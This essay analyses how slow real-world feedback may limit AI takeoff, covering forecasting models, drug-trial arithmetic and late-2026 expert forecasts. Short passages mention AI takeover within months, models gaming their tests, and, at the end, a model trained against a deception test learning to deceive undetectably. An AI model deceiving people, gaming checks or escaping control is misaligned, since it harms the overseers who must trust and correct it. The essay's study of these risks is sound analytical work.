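As evidence, Greenblatt pointed to how models handle unfamiliar software. He estimated that in an hour a current model can learn a large program about as well as a person who has spent a few weeks on it, though not as well as someone with two years' experience. Earlier models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might have matched only a person who had spent a day on it.

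Patel wasn't convinced. He said the very clever people he knows aren't much use in fields they don't understand, and that a bright graduate suddenly put in charge of nuclear talks with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt asked how long the graduate would have to prepare. He thinks most fields are fairly shallow, so a quick learner with time to practise and talk to people could do a pretty good job.

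Software is a favourable case for Greenblatt's argument, because the whole program is written down and the model can run it. Much of what TSMC's engineers know has probably never been written down, and a silicon wafer takes around three months to pass through an advanced factory. An engineer who has to see one batch before changing the next gets about four rounds of feedback a year. An AI that learned ten times as much from each round would make as much progress in a year as the engineer makes in ten. That is a large advantage where feedback is scarce, but the AI would still have to wait three months to learn anything from its first batch.

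Reed anticipated this reply and asked how researchers in a data centre could tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test the methods on, which evolution had. Cindy Wu made a related objection to Patel, that most of the work of building general AI is defining good measures of progress.

Patel thinks good tests of learning already exist. Developers could measure how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or check whether one that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. These are sensible and would probably expose a system that had only memorised its training tasks. But a video game gives prompt feedback and its rules don't change. An AI could become brilliant at learning from such feedback and still be no better than a good manager at learning from one ambiguous result that arrives after five years.

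Models that keep learning after release also face technical problems. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, by 张, reports on a panel of AI researchers hosted by Patel. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, described Cursor's coding model, Composer, whose developers test an updated version every five hours and keep it only if it has improved. But when updates are small, frequent and made for a single company or task, some methods make a model lose its general abilities after a few hundred rounds. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. In-context learning avoids the loss of abilities, but limits the model to what it can read during the task.

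Having to learn through real work might not slow AI down as much as Reed expects. Greenblatt suggested to Patel that many AIs could learn in parallel and combine what they found. If a thousand copies started work at different firms on the same day, each could have the others' experience by the end of the week. AI would still have to practise in the world, as Reed says, but this might take only months in jobs where results come quickly.

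### Can simulations replace customers and voters?

Reed gives two reasons why simulation fails. One is that nobody inside the data centre can tell whether simulated success is real. If researchers built a test to make the next Claude better at winning presidential elections, a higher score might mean it had improved at winning elections or just at taking the test, and only an election would show which.

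The other is what he calls a Hayekian point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he says Ludwig von Mises made it first. People reveal what they value by choosing between real offers, and the information doesn't exist until they choose. A supermarket chain can't collect it early, however good its surveys are. This is a stronger claim than that the data are expensive or private.

He illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. Before each game he spends weeks planning his moves and reading strategy advice, but the other players make his plan useless within five minutes. He expects much the same to happen to a superintelligence fresh from a data centre.

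The Hayekian point applies to people too. A human executive entering a new market doesn't know what customers will choose either, so this missing information can't explain why an AI would do worse. Many choices are also fairly predictable from earlier ones, which is how supermarkets know roughly how much milk to order. If the player who adapts best during a game of Twilight Imperium usually wins, the example supports Greenblatt's idea of training AI to adapt.

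Companies can also learn a good deal from the world without deploying AI across the economy. A retailer can try a new price in twenty shops for a month, and an AI could plan hundreds of such trials. Reed's own example of drones supports this point. He doubts that a future Claude could design a better military drone without advice from someone at the front or the chance to see its first prototypes crash. A few conversations with soldiers and some crashed prototypes would cost much less than putting AI into thousands of businesses.

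He also makes an exception for programming and some marketing, communications and legal work, which AI companies can practise in-house because they are their own customers. He says they could even build factories and pay the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks that would be slow and very expensive, and he counts it as another way of being held back by the real economy.

### What changed Patel's mind

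At the start of 2026, Patel (2026) thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away or more, but by November he expected it by 2030. He explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Models were now connecting different subjects to make discoveries. Two years earlier, Patel had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why they weren't doing this when they knew so many subjects.

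Patel agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics, but he thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, and they value a proof partly because it might lead to new theory, while AI companies mainly want to know what makes a model better. An AI that can work through thousands of well-defined problems, borrowing ideas from neighbouring fields, could therefore be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

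He also cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, along with figures from the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. So he changed his mind about how soon AI could match the best human AI researchers and how much progress would follow within a year.

This evidence doesn't show that an AI can learn management or diplomacy without practice, and Patel still agrees with much of what the sceptics say. He says that AI systems are currently worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't replace his video editor. He still thinks models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

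Patel argues that progress will be broad because earlier methods turned out to be more general than their inventors needed. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also worked for writing and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs. Patel also says that GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at basically everything. If automated researchers could fit that much progress into one year, he expects the resulting AI to be about as general as a person, and soon better.

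One weakness of the comparison with GPT-3 is that the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 already included a lot of the contact with the world that Reed considers necessary. AI companies sold their models to the public, heard what customers disliked and paid experts in many professions to write training material. A year of automated research could reproduce the improvements in methods and computing efficiency, but it couldn't gather six years' worth of customer feedback.

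Patel raised a similar difficulty in the debate. OpenAI had tried GPT-4.5 in practice before finding it disappointing, and he asked Greenblatt how an automated developer would know whether its next model had become better at politics or running a business. Greenblatt suggested testing the model on kinds of tasks kept out of its training, and giving it strange real-world jobs for a few days. If it did well at those, he thought it would probably do well over longer periods too. That seems reasonable for tasks that mostly need persistence, but a few days of testing wouldn't reveal much about judgments that look good for a year and then turn out badly.

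### Does AI need to master every profession?

Greenblatt's last reply to Patel was that the world could change radically even if AI stayed mediocre at politics, as long as it was excellent at research on chips, factories, robots and AI itself. He and Patel compared this to arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships and machine guns, and not needing to understand Parliament.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, goes further, arguing in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He expects superintelligence to be good at learning from experience in the real world, so its training wouldn't have to cover everything it would later do.

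Unlike Patel, Christiano did not come to this view recently. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. The year's results in mathematics therefore support his view mainly by making that world seem closer, and they don't test his claim about learning in the world.

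Reed and Christiano could both be right. Reed denies that a data centre will quickly produce an AI that is superhuman in every field, while Christiano says people could lose to an AI that falls short of that. A company with much better engineers and thousands of tireless negotiators can beat its rivals even if each negotiator is only average. So Reed's argument, even if correct, is less reassuring about the danger than it might seem.

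The main disagreement is over research on physical things. Reed doesn't think an isolated data centre could design mosquito-sized killer drones, whereas Greenblatt's scenario depends on AI designing robots and chip factories. Simulation is more useful here than in politics, because a circuit's behaviour doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. But real machines wear out and meet conditions that the simulation left out. 张 reports that when Patel asked what would most likely have prevented an explosion of superintelligence by 2036, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, named this gap between simulation and reality.

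### Waiting to learn and waiting for the world

Knowing more would remove some delays in slow fields but not others. Even if the supermarket chain had a perfect plan for entering a neighbouring country, builders would still need perhaps two years to build the shops. If the chain had no such plan and then spent three years finding out that customers preferred smaller shops, knowing this at the start would have avoided the second delay.

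An AI that learned more from each result, or had better archives, could shorten the three years. Choosing better which shops to build wouldn't shorten the two years of building. For that, the company would need more builders, faster permits or better construction methods, and an AI might help with all of these.

The two kinds of waiting also affect forecasts differently. An AI that has to wait for results to learn from becomes skilled later, and its advice is worse until they arrive. Waiting for the world delays only the effects of the advice, so an AI could be the best shop planner for two years before any shop it planned opened.

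### How much time could better prediction save in drug development?

Drug development involves both. The times below are rough, typical figures, and they vary a lot between diseases:

| Stage | Time | What better prediction could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a biological target and find a molecule that acts on it | 4 years | Most of the time |
| Test safety in animals and cells | 1 year | Some, if regulators accept other evidence |
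| Phase 1: test doses in a few dozen people | 1.5 years | A little |
| Phase 2: look for benefit in a few hundred patients | 2.5 years | Many failures, but less of the time for a drug that works |
| Phase 3: confirm the benefit, often in thousands of patients | 3 years | Some recruitment time, but not the follow-up |
| Regulators review the results | 1 year | Perhaps half |

These add up to 13 years, including four to choose the candidate and seven for trials in people. If AI cut choosing the candidate and the review to six months each, a successful drug would take nine years, which is about 1.4 times as fast.

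Better prediction would make a bigger difference to failures. Suppose that 50% of drugs pass Phase 1, 30% of those pass Phase 2, 60% of those pass Phase 3, and regulators approve 90% of the drugs that pass all three. Then about one in 12 drugs that enter trials would reach patients. If better choices raised the Phase 2 rate to 60% and the Phase 3 rate to 80%, about one in five would.

Predicting failures can also save time when researchers try one theory of a disease after another. If the first two drugs both fail at the end of Phase 3, the third enters trials 14 years after the first did. Someone who predicted both failures would have saved all 14 years. A company with enough money could also save them by testing all three drugs at once.

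An AI could learn to predict drug failures from decades of past drug results, many of which are in companies' private files. These results would help least with a new kind of treatment or a poorly understood disease.

A more effective drug also needs a smaller trial. Say that 20% of patients with some disease die within a year. By the usual statistical standards, the number of patients needed in each of two groups is

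$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the death rates without and with the drug. If the drug lowers the rate to 16%, each group needs about 1,440 patients. If it lowers the rate to 10%, about 200 are enough. At 100 new patients a month, recruitment would take 29 months for the weaker drug and four for the stronger one. But researchers would have to follow the last patient for a year in either case, so the trial would shrink from 41 months to 16.

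A trial that small could miss a dangerous side effect. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing even one case among 200 treated patients is only 18%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 treated patients, so regulators may want a large trial even when the benefit is obvious.

Researchers could save more time by measuring something that changes sooner than survival, such as a substance in the blood, but such proxies have failed badly. In 1989 a large American trial found that two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack also made patients more likely to die. An AI might find better proxies in old records, but researchers would still need long trials to confirm that a new treatment affects the proxy and survival in the same way.

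Even a company that was certain its drug worked would have to run trials, because regulators and doctors wouldn't share its certainty. If an AI had correctly predicted the results of many trials in a row, regulators might accept smaller ones, but building that record would take years of trials.

The COVID-19 vaccines show how short the whole process can be. The American company Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within about two days after the virus's genome was published in January 2020, helped by years of earlier research. American regulators authorised it that December, so nearly all of the eleven months went on testing and production. The trials were fast because their stages overlapped, the government paid for much of the work in advance, and the virus was spreading so quickly that a trial with 30,000 volunteers produced a clear result in under four months.

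An AI could help to organise trials in the same way for other diseases, but it couldn't make most of those diseases progress as quickly. Alzheimer's disease, which Reed doubts an isolated data centre could cure, usually gets worse over years. To find out whether a drug slows it, researchers have to wait until untreated patients have clearly declined.

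## How does slow feedback change forecasts of takeoff speed?

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work in a research programme 20 times faster, because the results are easy to check. It makes the other 20% only 1.5 times faster, because people still have to wait for results. A programme that used to take 100 weeks would need 4 weeks for the fast work and about 13 for the slow work, so it would go about 5.8 times as fast. If slow work had taken up half of the original time, the programme would go only about 2.8 times as fast. In general, where $s$ is the slow share of the original time and $f$ and $g$ are the speed-ups of the fast and slow work,

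$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{\frac{1-s}{f} + \frac{s}{g}}$$

These speed-ups are invented, but the pattern holds for similar numbers. Doubling the fast work's speed-up from 20 to 40 times would raise the programme's overall speed-up from 5.8 to only 6.5 times, while doubling the slow work's from 1.5 to 3 times would raise it to 9.4. Even if the fast work took no time at all, the programme could go no more than 7.5 times as fast.

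The calculation assumes that every project still needs the same amount of each kind of work. Researchers might instead replace slow work with a lot of extra fast work, for example by running simulations in place of a field trial. Say the substitute takes five times as much work as the step it replaces. Since AI does that work 20 times faster, it would still take only a quarter of the time the original step used to take. The overall speed-ups would then be:

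| Slow work that researchers replace | Slow work was 20% of the time | Slow work was 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Half | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| All | 11.1 | 6.7 |

With these numbers, substitution saves time unless the substitute needs more than about 13 times as much work. But the substitute also has to give the right answer. If a supermarket chain replaced its trial shops with simulated customers who behaved unlike real ones, it would get results sooner, but they would be wrong.

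### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The speeds in this calculation stay fixed, but in recursive self-improvement faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. The AI Futures Project's model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), includes this loop and gives research taste a central role. It works roughly like this:

1. Computing power and coding labour, human and AI, determine how many experiments a company can run. Extra coding makes up for scarce computing power only to a limited extent.
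2. The model multiplies the number of experiments by the company's research taste, which is the value it gets from each one.
3. The result is the company's research effort, which makes its software more efficient. Each further improvement takes more effort than the last.
4. Better software and more computing power produce a more capable AI, which codes faster and has better taste.

The model sets the taste of the median researcher at 1 and that of a one-in-a-thousand researcher, 3.1 standard deviations higher, at 3.7. For someone $z$ standard deviations above the median, this gives

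$$\text{taste} = 3.7^{\,z/3.1}$$

so each standard deviation makes experiments about 1.5 times as valuable. The formula is only an approximation, since the full model also puts an upper limit on taste.

Once AI can do all the coding, computing power limits the number of experiments, and takeoff speed depends mainly on how fast research taste improves. In 38% of the December 2025 simulations, better taste alone was enough to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come sooner than the last. In the median simulation, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

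The forecasters estimated how fast AI's research taste improves from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various measures. Those measures cover only tasks that somebody could score, so the estimate is too high if AI improves more slowly at research decisions that nobody can score.

The step from research to other professions is even less certain. The forecasters define TED-AI as a system that could automate 95% of American remote jobs, given three months to prepare and a large technology company's resources. Their model treats the distance from SAR to TED-AI as further progress on the same scale, a conversion they call "very rough". It doesn't separately represent how an AI would learn management from decisions that take years to judge. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that modelling data properly would lengthen the forecasts a bit, at least where AI-generated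 data isn't enough.

### The November 2026 update

In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. The figure comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic and is the pace with AI (about 2) divided by the pace without it (about 1.2).

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. It was also about five months ahead of the schedule in their AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect SAR to arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down, and they give chances of 35% to 65% that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. They compared several ways of forecasting SAR:

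| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much faster AI makes their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

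The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely heavily on information from a single company. The staff estimates may also be too high. On the other hand, only the last method in the table allows for AI speeding up research further. That method gives a later date if its simulations must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May.

The 1.7 comes from an assessment of progress on well-specified tasks. Using it to predict SAR assumes that AI will improve as quickly at the rest of AI research, and using it to predict TED-AI assumes the same for most other office work.

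The group's forecasts have changed a lot within a year. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo's median for SAR was 2031. By August 2026 he gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029, and in November he thought it would probably arrive in 2027. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already shifted to earlier dates for fully automated coding because AI agents were improving at programming faster than expected. Coding gives fast feedback, so that evidence had little bearing on fields with slower feedback.

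Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added one kind of delay to the forecasting model by requiring a company to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better software. This change makes a very fast takeoff less likely. Lifland's 80% range for fully automated coding in the update ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

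### Two kinds of research taste

Ron Bodkin (ronbodkin on LessWrong) adapted the AI Futures Model to include slow feedback within AI research. His model separates taste for what works at full scale (transfer) from taste for what has real value (validity). A company learns what transfers when it trains a large model, so AI can practise predicting transfer. Validity is harder to learn because the company has to notice when a model has gamed its tests and try the model on real work.

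In Bodkin's main scenario, AI's taste for transfer improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, as taste does in the AI Futures Model, but its taste for validity improves by only 0.5. TED-AI arrives in February 2029 in this scenario. If both kinds of taste improve by 3 standard deviations, TED-AI arrives in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's own median of July 2027.

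On the AI Futures Model's scale, an AI whose research taste improves by 3 standard deviations a year would go from the median researcher's level to that of a one-in-a-thousand researcher in about a year. At 0.5 standard deviations a year, that would take about six years. Yet TED-AI arrives only 20 months later in Bodkin's slower scenario, because the rest of the research keeps speeding up and fits several years' worth of progress into each calendar year.

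There is very little evidence for 0.5 rather than, say, 0.2 or 2. To estimate this number, researchers would need to know how often an AI's judgments about real value were right, and how that changed from one model to the next. Researcher quality is hard to measure even in people. Epoch AI's *Economics of Superstar AI Researchers* offers no good way to quantify it and notes that existing tests consist of small, isolated tasks.

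The best measurements cover a part of taste that is easy to score. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs experiments on a set problem and interprets the results, while another AI does all the coding. Twenty-four human experts worked on the same eight problems, and the best human attempt at each became the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the human standard, though the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

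Even for this part of taste, the rate of improvement depends on the measure. Efficiency doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and about every three months after that. But the models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. If doubling efficiency is the same as doubling taste in the AI Futures Model, doubling times of three and 14.6 months are equivalent to about 6.6 and 1.4 standard deviations a year. That conversion is loose because extra computing power has diminishing returns, but it shows that even the figure of 3 standard deviations a year is uncertain. The test provides almost no evidence about validity because the models were given the problem and the score.

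AI companies could measure validity by having models predict which product changes customers will still value six months later. They could score only a few rounds of such predictions before the date when the AI Futures Project expects TED-AI. Validity might also improve faster than Bodkin assumes, because companies learn a lot from their users.

### Feedback against diminishing returns

Forethought's model, published in March 2025, compares how many more AI researchers a company can run on the same chips as software improves with how much harder further improvements become to find. It doesn't separate taste from other research skills.

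The outcome depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Call this number $r$. If efficiency doubles every six months while the effort behind it doubles every year, $r$ is 2. Once AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. In a simple version of the model, each doubling then takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take:

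| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 20 months |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12 years |

Forethought concludes that $r$ is probably above 1. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, and also considers studies of image recognition, translation and games such as Go. All of these studies measure the computing power needed to reach a given score. Forethought admits that new abilities are much harder to measure than gains in efficiency, although new abilities have probably done more to make AI useful.

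Slow feedback could stop the acceleration even if $r$ is 2. The table assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of useful research. If many of them were waiting for results, doubling their number might produce only 41% more useful research, and each doubling of efficiency would take as long as the one before.

Forethought considers two similar obstacles, a shortage of computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train a new model. It thinks researchers can partly get around both, since more efficient methods also make experiments and training faster. Such methods can shorten delays inside a data centre, but they don't make customers react any sooner.

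The writer Ramez Naam argued in 2014 that improving intelligence gets harder so quickly that a runaway is unlikely. He pointed out that chip companies had long used computers to design better computers without causing a runaway. In Forethought's terms, he was arguing that $r$ is below 1. The example is less convincing for automated AI research, because chip companies still needed human engineers, who can't be copied.

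### Probabilities from both sides

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo debated takeoff in November 2026 in the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They discussed a loop in which AI makes ten years of progress in perhaps six months, with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data apart from what AI generates itself. Erdil put the chance of this happening within three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

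Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as AI's need for large amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI research is fully automated. The resulting systems would learn quickly from all sorts of experience. That would help where feedback is scarce, but not where a company has never recorded the outcome or hasn't had time to observe it.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, though he thinks there is a real chance of an intelligence explosion before 2030. These views are consistent if AI research can either speed itself up rapidly through software alone or has to wait for chips, factories and real-world experience. He and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely and that society needs a plan in either case.

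In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects the forecasts that people changed after METR's assessment. One is from Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months on the current path. Forecasts from a year earlier were much more cautious. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

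| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in METR's survey | August 2025 | 8% chance of threefold acceleration by 2029 |
| Experts in the same survey | August 2025 | 20% chance of threefold acceleration by 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | 10–20% chance of a software explosion within three years; full automation around 2040 |
| Bodkin's main scenario | November 2026 | TED-AI in February 2029 |
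| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Over 50% chance of a software explosion within three years |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months |

These forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. Someone could agree with Lifland and colleagues about SAR and with Erdil about full automation.

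Cautious forecasters have made mistakes too, although the recent shift towards earlier dates doesn't prove that the earliest are right. In Epoch AI's *disagreements on agi timelines*, one participant recalls expecting AI to take about twice as long as it did to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI companies' revenue to grow more slowly than it did. But mathematics is a checkable field, so the Olympiad mistake is weak evidence that AI will also progress faster than expected in fields with slow feedback.

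### The case for a gradual takeoff

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement". He thinks AI will become central to building AI, but that adding agents will bring diminishing returns, computing power will stay scarce, and parts of the work will remain hard to automate. This is compatible with METR's finding that progress has sped up, since his doubt is about whether the gains will keep compounding.

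Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, responded to Anthropic's chart of how much of its research work it hands over to AI by arguing that people read too much into such charts. A company can hand over many tasks without automating the whole process, and automating the process doesn't necessarily speed up progress. A year earlier, many people had expected a huge increase in software once AI wrote nearly all the code. AI now does so for many teams, but Narayanan says they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have gained.

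He also describes a "production-progress paradox" in science. Researchers can see immediately that they are producing more, but progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so they aim for output instead of progress. AI may make this worse if everyone uses similar models and their ideas become more alike. This is the same problem as low validity in Bodkin's model, applied to a whole field.

Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify. People would do the essential but hard-to-formalise work in between, and the larger their share, the more this would limit the pace. Research could still accelerate dramatically despite this bottleneck. If people keep 10% of the original work and get no faster at it, research could go up to ten times as fast.

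The comparison with software companies also has limits. The benefits to users may seem unclear only because nobody has measured them well, and METR's estimate is based mainly on how capable the models are, not on how much code people write. But those capability measurements use well-specified tasks, where Narayanan would expect AI to do best.

In his debate with Cotra, published by Asterisk, Narayanan said AI often has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, and that this limits how fast it can progress. His career advice in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* fits this view, since he recommends building skills that complement AI, along with taste and judgment. That is good advice if feedback on judgment stays slow, but AI could still learn some judgment from records of people's decisions.

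### Fast in software, slow elsewhere

Cotra measures takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology fit into one calendar year, which separates progress in software from its effects. She imagines AI taking over all intellectual work in 2028 and describes three views of what would follow.

In the fast view, AI improves itself until it is far beyond human ability within months, while batteries and spacecraft hardly change. It then needs only days, weeks or months to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. In the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical work behind chips and data centres before it can improve itself this quickly, so the world changes beyond recognition over a few years. Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried about AI catastrophe expect no takeoff at all, and think AI might speed up research a little or just keep it from slowing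 down.

Suppose a new battery takes six years of thinking and design and four years of building and testing. If AI did all the thinking and design instantly, development would go 2.5 times as fast. To fit a century of progress into one year, AI would also have to make the building and testing go 40 times as fast.

The fast view therefore depends heavily on eliminating slow tests. An AI that understood chemistry much better might need to build only one battery where people built fifty, and robots could test many designs at once. But to find out sooner how a battery ages over eight years, a company needs a reliable way to speed up ageing, and it can't be sure the method works for a new material until some batteries have aged normally. Drug development has similar delays, which limited the speed-up in the earlier example to about 1.4 times.

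So AI could go from SAR to TED-AI within months while physical technology advances at two or three times its old pace. Cotra notes that if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country could probably impose its will on everyone else. But at 2.5 times the old pace, six months would produce only as much weapons development as 15 months did before. The same lead would give a much larger advantage in cyberattacks, which need no factories and let attackers learn quickly whether they worked.

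### Will safety research fall behind?

AI companies also want to use AI to research how to keep AI safe. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) raises the concern that this research could speed up later than research on making AI more capable if its results are harder to check. The paper points out that much safety research involves questions no automatic check can settle, such as what risks future systems will pose, or whether a model is deceiving people, which depends on what it believes and intends.

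Suppose the speed-ups are the same as in the earlier bottleneck calculation, and slow work makes up 20% of capabilities research and 50% of safety research. In one calendar year, capabilities research would make 5.8 years of progress at the old pace, and safety research would make 2.8. The gap would grow by three years of progress every calendar year, even if the company treated both equally.

To measure AI's judgment, Baig and colleagues had an older Claude model write proposals for safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers could change their scores after discussing disagreements. The test used only 92 pairs of proposals, for which the researchers were strongly confident in their scores. Other researchers would agree with the chosen answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

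This only weakly supports a lag. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance. The test also measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. If the researchers share a mistaken idea about what makes a good project, a model that avoided it would get a lower score.

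The study also has no matching test for capabilities research, where human judgment may be no better. In Wen and colleagues' test, neither the experts nor the general AI models of the time did better than chance at picking which of two research ideas had worked better. So a low score on safety proposals doesn't show that AI is worse at judging them than at judging other research. A better argument for a lag is that capabilities researchers can correct a bad guess by running an experiment and looking at the score, while safety researchers often can't.

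Baig and colleagues say that some safety research is fairly easy to measure, and AI should speed that part up as much as it does programming. Companies could also give safety a larger share of their AI researchers and computing power, or slow down capabilities research until safety catches up. More researchers would help least with questions that depend on seeing how a new model behaves over months of use.

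Safety researchers could shorten the lag by turning more of their questions into scored tests, but a bad test might be worse than a slow answer. If developers trained a model to pass a test for deception, it could learn to deceive people in ways the test doesn't detect, and its score would still go up.
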